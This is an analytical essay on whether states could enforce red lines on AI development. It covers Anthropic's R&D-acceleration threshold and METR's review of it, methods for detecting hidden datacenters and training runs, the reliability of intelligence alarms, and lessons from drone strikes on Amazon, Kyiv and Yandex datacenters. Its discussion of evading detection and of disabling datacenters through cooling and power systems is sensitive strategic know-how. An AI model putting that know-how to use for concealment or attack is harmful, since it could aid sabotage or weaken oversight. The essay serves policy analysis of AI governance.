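Developers also keep making models more capable after the main training run, through further training and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). A model that passes an inspection in March might therefore cross the red line by June.

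Tests of these skills have not provided a firm boundary either. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that some systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks. By that measure, developers had crossed the virology line before anyone proposed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

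### Anthropic's own threshold

The red line could also be set at a certain speed of AI progress. Anthropic has tried this, though as a company safety rule and not as a red line between states. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet its threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of capability progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

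On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A document dated 9 November said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though the company was uncertain. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

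Anthropic had good reason not to wait for observations. It told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", and admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

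METR's review was part of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the central estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

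If a foreign government had adopted the same threshold as its red line, it would have seen no public sign of a breach in July, and in August it would have read that the company was still below the line. In November it would have had an admission from the developer itself, which is better evidence than most intelligence agencies can expect to get. But the admission was a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The government would have had no particular training run to sabotage. It could have attacked the company's research as a whole based on a prediction, or waited for measurements that might arrive months late. The announcement would have been more useful as grounds for demanding talks or an inspection.

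A state that used such announcements as triggers would probably also stop receiving them. When Anthropic met the threshold, it planned closer monitoring, security research and alignment tests, and was not required to halt. But if an announcement could lead to sabotage, a company and its government would have a strong reason to keep quiet or to interpret the rule narrowly.

The red line would leave plenty of room for interpretation. An early version of Anthropic's threshold was automating the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerating progress. A later version was compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic then acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in capabilities.

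Those readings differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress may require AI to make researchers about ten times faster, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. On the productivity reading, Anthropic had passed the threshold long before. On the reading it intended, Anthropic and METR could still disagree about whether the threshold had been reached. A company can correct its wording as it learns, but if two governments discovered such a misunderstanding during a crisis, they might already have acted on it.

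### Ambiguity and talks

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They note that American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Law also works with vague terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They would have states begin with a somewhat ambiguous line and use continuing talks to clarify how each would respond to particular developments.

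An ambiguous red line has an advantage against small steps, because a rival that knows the exact line can work right up to it, while one that is unsure may stop earlier. But the comparison with the power grid is weak, because a blackout is obvious. Both governments would know that something serious had happened even if they had never agreed on a threshold. There would be no such obvious sign when a laboratory automated the last tenth of its research. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable, using evidence from both sides, and rival states have no such court.

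A paused leader needs a red line both to deter its rival and to decide when its own pause has become unsafe and it has to resume work or attack. The rival's uncertainty doesn't help the leader make that decision. If a paused leader spends two months arguing about whether its rival has gone too far, it loses at least two months of its lead, whereas a leader that is still developing AI can tolerate that delay.

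The leader could separate the two purposes by keeping an ambiguous line in public and an exact one in private. For example, it might announce that it won't tolerate a bid for dominance, while its cabinet agrees to act once the rival reaches twice the old pace. The leader would still need to be able to tell when the rival had crossed the private line, and Anthropic's case suggests that outsiders can't measure pace well enough. Secrecy would also make joining the pause less attractive, because a rival that doesn't know how far it must hold back can't be sure that doing so will protect it from sabotage.

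Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is stronger where it relies on talks, though talks take time. They argue that inspections and other transparency measures could eventually let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. MIRI finds this circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, but the threat requires a red line that states can monitor, and they may need inspectors to monitor it. MIRI suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, though it calls such threats unprecedented.

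There may be little time to agree on a red line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic is plausibly close to fully automating its research by the end of 2027. A leader that pauses first and negotiates the red line afterwards would use up its lead during the talks, and its rival would have little reason to hurry.

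### Limits on training runs and chips

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of computing power in datacenters. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits, because it would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of policing its final stage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They use this finding to argue for keeping chips away from terrorists, but it is also part of the case for a line like MIRI's.

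A limit on the size of training runs would leave rivals free to train smaller models and to run existing ones. Two governments could also state the limit in the same terms, because it is a number. Its weakness is that computing power is only one source of progress. According to Cotra, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. She estimates that for software alone to double the overall pace of progress, it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

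Those figures make it possible to estimate how well a limit would protect a lead. Let s be software's share of normal progress. To double total progress without faster growth in computing power, software must contribute 1 + s instead of s. The ratio (1 + s)/s is 3 when s is one half and 2.5 when s is two thirds, so the figures imply that software supplies between half and two thirds of normal progress. A rival that could no longer enlarge its training runs would keep that fraction of its old pace, and a six-month lead would last nine to twelve months.

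That might just cover a year's pause, but only if software improves at its normal rate. If AI had sped up the rival's software work as much as Cotra's calculation implies for Anthropic, the rival would advance at 1.5 to 1.7 times the old pace through software alone, and the lead would last about four months. Yudkowsky's proposal to keep lowering the limit as methods improve addresses this problem. The limit also needs to count all the compute used to train a model and its predecessors, or a rival could train one large system through a series of small runs.

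Limiting chips would slow software too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, that computing power has about as much weight as the researchers' labour. A ban on new datacenters also gives the longest warning, since a rival has to build the site before it can train anything there.

But a ban on construction leaves existing chips in use, and a rival may already own enough for a dangerous project. Wildeford also notes that developers increasingly spread training across several sites, which would weaken a rule about large sites. And chips are used for harmless work too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid attacking datacenters that merely run consumer services, but the number of chips is not enough to distinguish those datacenters from a project to build superintelligence.

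### A line for a paused state

A leading state that wants to avoid being overtaken needs a limit on training, backed by a limit on chips, because a rival can overtake it without violating a ban on recursive self-improvement or on dangerous capabilities. Those two bans could still provide extra warning.

The leader must also decide whether the rival has to stop where it is or may first catch up. Stopping at once would keep the rival in second place, which gives it a strong reason to refuse. A ceiling at the leader's present level would let the rival catch up with the leader but not overtake it. A commenter on Wildeford's essay defending the MAIM paper offers some support for this arrangement, arguing that the gap between two states' capabilities endangers them more than the level either has reached. But if the leader paused because its present systems were already close to dangerous, a ceiling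 would allow a second government to build systems just as dangerous.

The leader has to observe the same limit it sets for its rival, or the rival cannot distinguish a pause from preparation for a sprint. The leader can keep using existing systems, including in its armed forces, and its safety researchers can train small experimental models below the limit. Further training of existing models is harder to classify because it can make them safer and more capable at once. The simplest rule is to count it towards the limit.

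Using existing AI to design a successor should count as resuming, even if the leader trains nothing. A leader that spent a year collecting better algorithms would end its pause with much of the progress it had promised to forgo. Starting a training run above the limit would count too. If the agreed line covers chips, building new datacenters would also count.

The leader also needs to decide in advance when a breach by its rival would end the pause. Suppose it needs R months to return to full speed, its lead is L months, and the rival is advancing at s times the leader's old pace. It must then decide to resume within

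L/s − R

months of the rival's breach. With a six-month lead and a two-month restart, it has four months if the rival keeps to the old pace and one month if the rival goes twice as fast. At the tenfold speed of a recursion the result is negative, so a leader that waited for a recursion to begin would already be too late to resume in time.

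## Seeing whether the rival has crossed the line

The leader's deadline for resuming runs from the day its rival breaks the limit, but the leader can act only once it notices. If its intelligence agencies take three of the four months in the earlier example to detect the breach, the leader has one month left to confirm the report, decide and give the order.

### What shows from outside

Frontier training needs many chips working together, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a datacenter can be before outsiders can't find it. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test they cite, a program for spotting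 datacenters in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Whether such small sites matter depends on where the red line is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals whose caps on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, a hidden site would take the following times to complete a run.

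| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible sign | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 3 days | 10 months |

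A rival would need about 80,000 chips to break the loosest cap within a twelve-month pause. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. A cap of 10²⁵ is much harder to police, because a site too small for satellites to detect could break it within the year. The cap would also have to fall as software improved, so even smaller sites could break it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

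A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Aircraft can take closer pictures but need access to the rival's airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from the rival's power companies. Even with the records, a steady load of 10 megawatts might belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

Chip sales are another source of evidence. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites, and identified the buildings that house 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the number of chips unaccounted for to about a million. That is over ten times what a rival would need to break the loosest cap, although the missing chips may be scattered among many owners.

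A determined state could also build datacenters underground or on the seabed. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. But *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) observes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect datacenters on the seabed.

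But a rival could carry out the forbidden run in a known datacenter instead of a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI datacenters from other kinds. Infrared images may show that a site is running, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, which algorithms they use, or how good the resulting model is.

### Arnold's observability critique

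Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) bases its critique of MAIM on this gap. He thinks the MAIM paper relies too much on computing power, chips and datacenters as measures of progress. A state could also advance through new algorithms, new model architectures or ways of learning from less data, none of which requires conspicuous construction.

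His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Counting DeepSeek's chips would have led them to underestimate the company.

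A state could also miss an advance because it happened too fast. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. In that scenario, a laboratory could deploy a breakthrough, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understood it. Even under the slower projections that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, a paused leader would have little time.

Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many places. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and China would have to watch them all, although their poor security makes that easier. China also has several laboratories, some with more than one site. American agencies have more trouble getting inside them because Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. This suggests that espionage would protect an American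 pause less well than a Chinese one. Some Chinese companies publish their models, which lets the United States test them, but a company attempting a secret breakout could stop publishing.

Each side would also have reason to mislead the other. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information, perhaps with AI's help, to appear less advanced than it is. A spy who enters a laboratory to monitor its progress can also steal from it. Theft would mostly hurt a paused leader, which has little to gain from copying a rival that is behind but could lose its lead in a day if the rival stole its best model.

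Relying on hardware would also cause false alarms. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials then activate their sabotage plans against a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger and want states to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, but Arnold doubts that either government would do so accurately and in time.

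His remedies are to track algorithms, architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy along with hardware, and to set clear thresholds for action. Talent and energy are useful additions, since outsiders can notice new power plants or well-known researchers who stop publishing. Algorithms, architectures and data efficiency are among the hardest things to observe from abroad. An agency that adds them to its list will know what to look for but will have no new way to find it. A longer list of warning signs will also produce more false alarms unless analysts require several signs to agree.

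Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to other critics, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. Even if they are right, that offers little to a leading state considering a pause. While it is still developing AI, the state has some protection if it fails to detect a rival's advance, because its own models are improving too. If it pauses, it gives up that protection and depends on its intelligence agencies instead.

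### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of rivals are secretly breaking out, and that intelligence agencies flag 80% of those and wrongly flag 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 rivals, 100 are breaking out, and the agencies flag 80 of them. They also flag 135 of the 900 that are not. Of the 215 alarms, 80 are correct, or 37%.

An alarm therefore nearly quadruples the chance of a breakout, but only to 37%. A leader that struck at every alarm would hit an innocent rival 63% of the time, and might start a war by doing so. Even if sabotage always worked and had no downside when it hit the right target, striking would make sense only if missing a real breakout were at least 1.7 times as bad as attacking an innocent rival (63/37). If sabotage worked 60% of the time, as in the earlier model, missing a breakout would have to be about 2.8 times as bad.

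Resuming AI development is less drastic, and the leader can stop again if the alarm proves false. But if the agencies made a fresh assessment every three months, each with an independent 15% chance of a false alarm, a rival that kept its word for a year would have a 48% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.85⁴). A leader that resumed at the first alarm would therefore abandon about half the pauses its rival was respecting within a year, and the rival would see the leader break the agreement first.

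Waiting lets the leader check the first alarm against a second source. If that source is independent and of the same quality, a second alarm raises the chance of a breakout to 76%, and the absence of one lowers it to 12%. But real sources are rarely that independent. For example, two agencies that both count chips will misread the same cloud computing project. Requiring two alarms before acting also means missing 36% of breakouts instead of 20%.

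Confirming a breach also takes time. Suppose the first alarm comes two months after the breach and confirmation takes another month. By then, the leader still has a month before it must end its pause if the rival is working at its old pace, but it is already two months late if the rival is working twice as fast.

A leader can trust an alarm less when the threat deters more rivals. If only 2% of rivals were breaking out, an alarm would be right one time in ten. If half were breaking out, it would be right 84% of the time, but the absence of an alarm would be little comfort, since 19% of unflagged rivals would be breaking out. In the original example, only 2.5% of unflagged rivals are breaking out, so the same intelligence is much more useful for reassuring a leader than for justifying an attack. To make alarms 90% reliable in that example, the agencies would have to cut their false-alarm rate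 from 15% to about 1%.

A single alarm of this quality justifies demanding an explanation and preparing to resume. If the leader cut its restart time from two months to two weeks by reserving chips and reassembling its research teams, it would gain six weeks to check whether the rival had crossed the line. It would need to tell the rival about these preparations, because they could themselves look like a breakout.

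### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how hard this judgment can be even with the developer's help. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

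METR's estimated doubling is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and concerns well-specified tasks. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That range would matter a great deal to a paused leader. A leader with a six-month lead that needed two months to restart would have 2.6 months to respond if the rival worked 1.3 times as fast as before, one month if it worked twice as fast, and no time if it worked three times as fast.

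Outsiders had less evidence. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Scores from recent internal models weakened that argument and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR dated each model by when most employees gained access to it. Brinsa points out that anyone who watches only public launches will miss a model that is already helping to build its successor.

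Most of METR's best evidence remains private, because Anthropic thought publishing it could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, notes that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

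METR's range of 1.3 to 3 already took the redacted evidence into account, so publishing that evidence would not have removed the uncertainty. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. A government with access to a foreign laboratory might therefore still have similar doubts.

The access also had limits. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A pause that allowed safety research would depend on that kind of check. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, and international inspectors who depend on a host's goodwill would feel the same pressure.

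A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than METR did. It could not interview staff openly, and the rival might plant false data. But any documents it stole would be unredacted. METR was also trying to measure the pace of research, which is harder than finding out whether a developer has started a training run above a fixed size. Its experience is therefore stronger evidence against red lines based on speed than against a limit on training runs.

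### Verification methods and their readiness

Anthropic's reason for its redactions would apply even more strongly between rival states, because evidence that reassures a rival may also help it catch up. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that a project follows the rules while revealing little else about it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using satellite images and public information to identify suspect sites, which inspectors would then visit. For known datacenters, its suggestions include two from the International Atomic Energy Agency: watching the equipment with tamper-evident cameras and checking the building's design for hidden rooms. Measurements of power use might also show whether chips were training models or running them. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors rerun some of a developer's declared computations to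 check that it had described them honestly.

Some of these methods are much closer to use than others.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large datacenter exists and is running | Usable now, without the rival's consent |
| Inspectors and cameras | What equipment a known site holds | Familiar from nuclear inspections, but needs consent |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Where newly made chips go | Feasible while few firms can make them, with details unsettled |
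| Location reports from chips | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Simple in principle, but existing chips are probably open to tampering |
| Measuring or rerunning computations | Whether chips are training new models | Proposed, but not yet dependable |
| AI inspectors | Whether a project complies, without exposing its secrets | Speculative |

Chip tracking looks practical because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But tracking new chips doesn't find chips a rival already has. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could in principle control new chips and known datacenters well enough, and that undeclared chips are the weak point. They do not consider how the United States and China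 would check each other's enforcement.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors can't be sure what a datacenter is doing, its owner should switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. States could arrange this sooner than a system that monitors what running chips compute, but a paused state would give up more, because the existing AI systems running on those chips would stop too. A leading state that wants reliable checks soon may therefore have to shut down more than the pause itself requires.

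AI inspectors are meant to check compliance without leaking a project's secrets. An AI system at the site would examine the project's code and commands and might report only whether the project complied. Human inspectors would be riskier because they might remember and pass on what they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues called the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" in March 2025. Arnold objected in August that the tools did not exist and might not arrive until AI had passed critical thresholds. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja described newer verification research as promising but early. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 collection of methods from eight detailed proposals does not include AI inspectors.

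Both governments would also have to trust the inspector. Its maker could design it to leak secrets or overlook certain violations. The rival would have particular reason to suspect a system built by the state with the best AI.

### Whether threats can win inspections

Most of these methods need the rival's consent, so MIRI's charge of circularity applies. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make the rival accept inspections, but the threat itself depends on inspections. A rival that knows the leader can't see its training runs will expect to get away with a breach, and has little reason to let inspectors in.

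MIRI's proposed solution is to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Even if a government opened its datacenters under pressure, the other side would have to examine what it was shown very carefully before trusting it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". At first, a state would rely on spying to back a crude threat against projects too large to hide. That threat would lead its rival to accept inspections, which would then let the state enforce stricter limits.

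The earlier figures suggest that this could work even with poor intelligence. If the leader sabotaged every project its agencies flagged, a rival that broke out would face an 80% chance of attack and one that complied would face 15%. The false alarms that make striking so dangerous for the leader would also give a compliant rival a reason to admit inspectors, because doing so would remove that 15% risk. But this works only if the rival believes that the leader would act on an alarm that is wrong 63% of the time. If it expects the leader to hold back, MIRI's objection still applies.

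A rival's refusal to admit inspectors would also be evidence of a breakout. Suppose that, after an alarm, 90% of rivals that are breaking out refuse inspection, as do 30% of innocent rivals, because they have secrets to protect. A refusal would then raise the chance of a breakout from 37% after the alarm alone to 64%. If AI inspectors could protect those secrets well enough that only 10% of innocent rivals refused, a refusal would raise it to 84%. The leader could make refusal harder to excuse by opening its own datacenters first. A paused state would give up less by doing this than a state with a frontier training run to protect.

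## Whether physical strikes can stop an AI project

Suppose the leader has confirmed that its rival is breaking out and attacks. If the leader began a twelve-month pause with a six-month lead, the attack must set the rival back by more than six months for the leader to still be ahead when the pause ends.

### The cost of burying a datacenter

Hendrycks and his co-authors claimed in 2025 that a state can neither defend a large datacenter against a capable attacker nor bury it cheaply. They estimated that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

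Time now looks like a bigger obstacle than money to building a data center underground. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites projections that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could pass a trillion dollars by 2027. A government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence could probably find a few hundred billion dollars. But if an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. A rival that began digging when the leader paused would not finish before a one-year pause ended, so burial helps only a rival that started years earlier.

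Even a finished bunker would leave a project's power lines and cooling outlets exposed where they reach the surface. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* points out that servers need less cooling equipment underground because it is cooler there. This helps a small bunker, but a site with 100,000 H100s still has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat. Brookings notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. An attacker could therefore halt a buried project without reaching the chips, though the project would recover sooner if the chips survived.

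*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes bunkers as an expensive niche, even after attacks on Amazon's datacenters that spring led companies to discuss them. According to Semafor, burying every datacenter is unrealistic, but a company could bury its central systems or most important data. Datacenters can also be protected with reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences, but Brookings warns that these are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

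### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran hit Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April.

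Much of the damage was indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* lists shock waves, fires, failed cooling systems and flooding from fire-suppression equipment. Amazon told customers that its Emirati datacenters could not reliably run their applications, although some work continued normally. It stopped billing them, urged them to move to other regions and restore their data from remote backups, and expected repairs to take several months.

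On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its Emirati zones (groups of datacenters that can run independently of one another). Recovery in two other Emirati zones was still incomplete, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Most customers had nevertheless resumed operations elsewhere. The attacks did much more lasting harm to the sites than to the work customers had been doing there.

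The possibility of another attack also slowed recovery. Tom's Hardware noted during the truce that Amazon would be taking a risk by starting repairs while fighting might resume, and that a chip shortage could delay them further. An attacker may therefore prolong the delay somewhat just by remaining able to strike again.

### Kyiv and Yandex

Russia began a series of attacks on datacenters in Kyiv in September 2026. Its defence ministry said the datacenters processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that about ten in the capital were damaged that month, as Первак reported in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

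The effects varied widely. After one attack, about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble with their internet connections, but a provider whose main equipment was in a damaged datacenter restored service to most customers in about two hours (Antoniuk, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, 2026). On 25 September a strike damaged a site belonging to the company Datagroup, but its services continued from backup sites. The next day another company, Cosmonova, had to shut its datacenter, which interrupted several television channels. Both facilities were in office buildings (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026), so an attacker could hardly have hit them without endangering other people.

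Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and much of the country's cloud computing. Drones hit three of Yandex's six large datacenters: Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful site in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026).

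Russians could not order taxis, make payments or read their email, and the failures spread to banks, shops and news sites that stored data with Yandex. Yandex had regularly practised shutting one datacenter and shifting its load to the other five, but it had not planned for drones or for losing so much at once. It ran out of spare capacity and arranged for rival companies to take some of its customers.

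Yandex recovered data faster than it could replace hardware. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that by 10 November, a month after the last of the three strikes, Yandex had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The remaining 2.84%, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was permanently lost. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. New equipment could take up to six months to arrive. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites suppliers who thought much of it would be nearly impossible to get before the end of the year.

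Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers. Two were at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), so all three were in the datacenters that shut down completely. On 16 October the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the machines use American A100 chips that Russia could not easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and it had already moved them, as Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported.

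If Yandex's account is true, Ukraine closed two datacenters used to train AI without destroying the training chips, though Yandex had an obvious interest in playing down its losses. Yandex was still installing the machines at their new sites on 26 October, so they had probably been idle for at least two weeks, which is far short of six months.

### What a regional war can show

Nobody has reported that any of these attacks interrupted the training of a frontier model. Amazon's customers lost ordinary cloud services and stored data, and the Kyiv sites carried internet traffic and television. Yandex does train language models, but a university aligned with the Kremlin estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Yandex's supercomputers have a combined speed of 50.36 petaflops, according to The Insider. That implies a few thousand A100 chips if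 the speed was measured at the precision used in supercomputer rankings. A developer would need about 80,000 H100s, which are faster than A100s, to exceed the loosest proposed cap on training runs within a year.

The same attack might disrupt a frontier cluster more. A cloud company can move its customers a few at a time to wherever there is room, and Yandex could move its supercomputers separately because they do not depend on one another. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, so damage to part of the site may stop the whole run. The owner of a damaged cluster of 100,000 chips would have to find another site with about 100 megawatts of spare power.

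Unlike a cloud company, though, an AI developer does not have to keep a service running for the public while it recovers. It can stop, move its equipment and resume from a saved copy.

Distance also limits the comparison. Iran attacked targets across the Persian Gulf, and Ukraine attacked sites several hundred kilometres from its border, but the United States and China would have to strike each other across the Pacific. Even so, the attacks are some evidence against relying on air defence. After more than four years of war, Russia still failed to protect a major technology company from three strikes in four days. Other Russian datacenter operators have since bought equipment to protect their power and cooling systems from drones.

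The Yandex strikes show that a state can attack datacenters in a nuclear power's homeland without provoking a nuclear reply. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and Russia had attacked Ukrainian datacenters first. Iran hit American property in other countries while American aircraft were bombing Iran. A leading state that had paused its AI development would probably be at peace with the rival it attacked, and would have to expect some form of retaliation.

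### Hundreds of targets, or ten

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that MAIM's threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He first argued this in an essay with two colleagues at RAND.

The claim is that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets and could not do so by conventional means. The second part is plausible for bombers and missiles, which would have to cross an ocean and get through air defences repeatedly. It is less certain for drones launched from inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases at once. But such an operation takes a long time to prepare, and a leader that discovers a breach may have only a month or two to act.

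An attacker might need to hit hundreds of targets if the rival's computing is spread out, but public research doesn't yet show how concentrated computing is in either country. Epoch AI has tied only about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular buildings. The other 17 million could be in a few dozen vast campuses or many hundreds of ordinary datacenters.

It is still possible to work out how the answer depends on concentration. Let f be the share of its computing power that the rival loses, and r the number of months it needs to replace the loss. If progress is proportional to computing power, the rival loses a share f of its progress for r months, and the delay is

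f × r.

A rival that loses half its computing power for a year is set back six months. If the rival can replace its losses within six months, an attacker has to destroy all of its computing power to cause the same delay.

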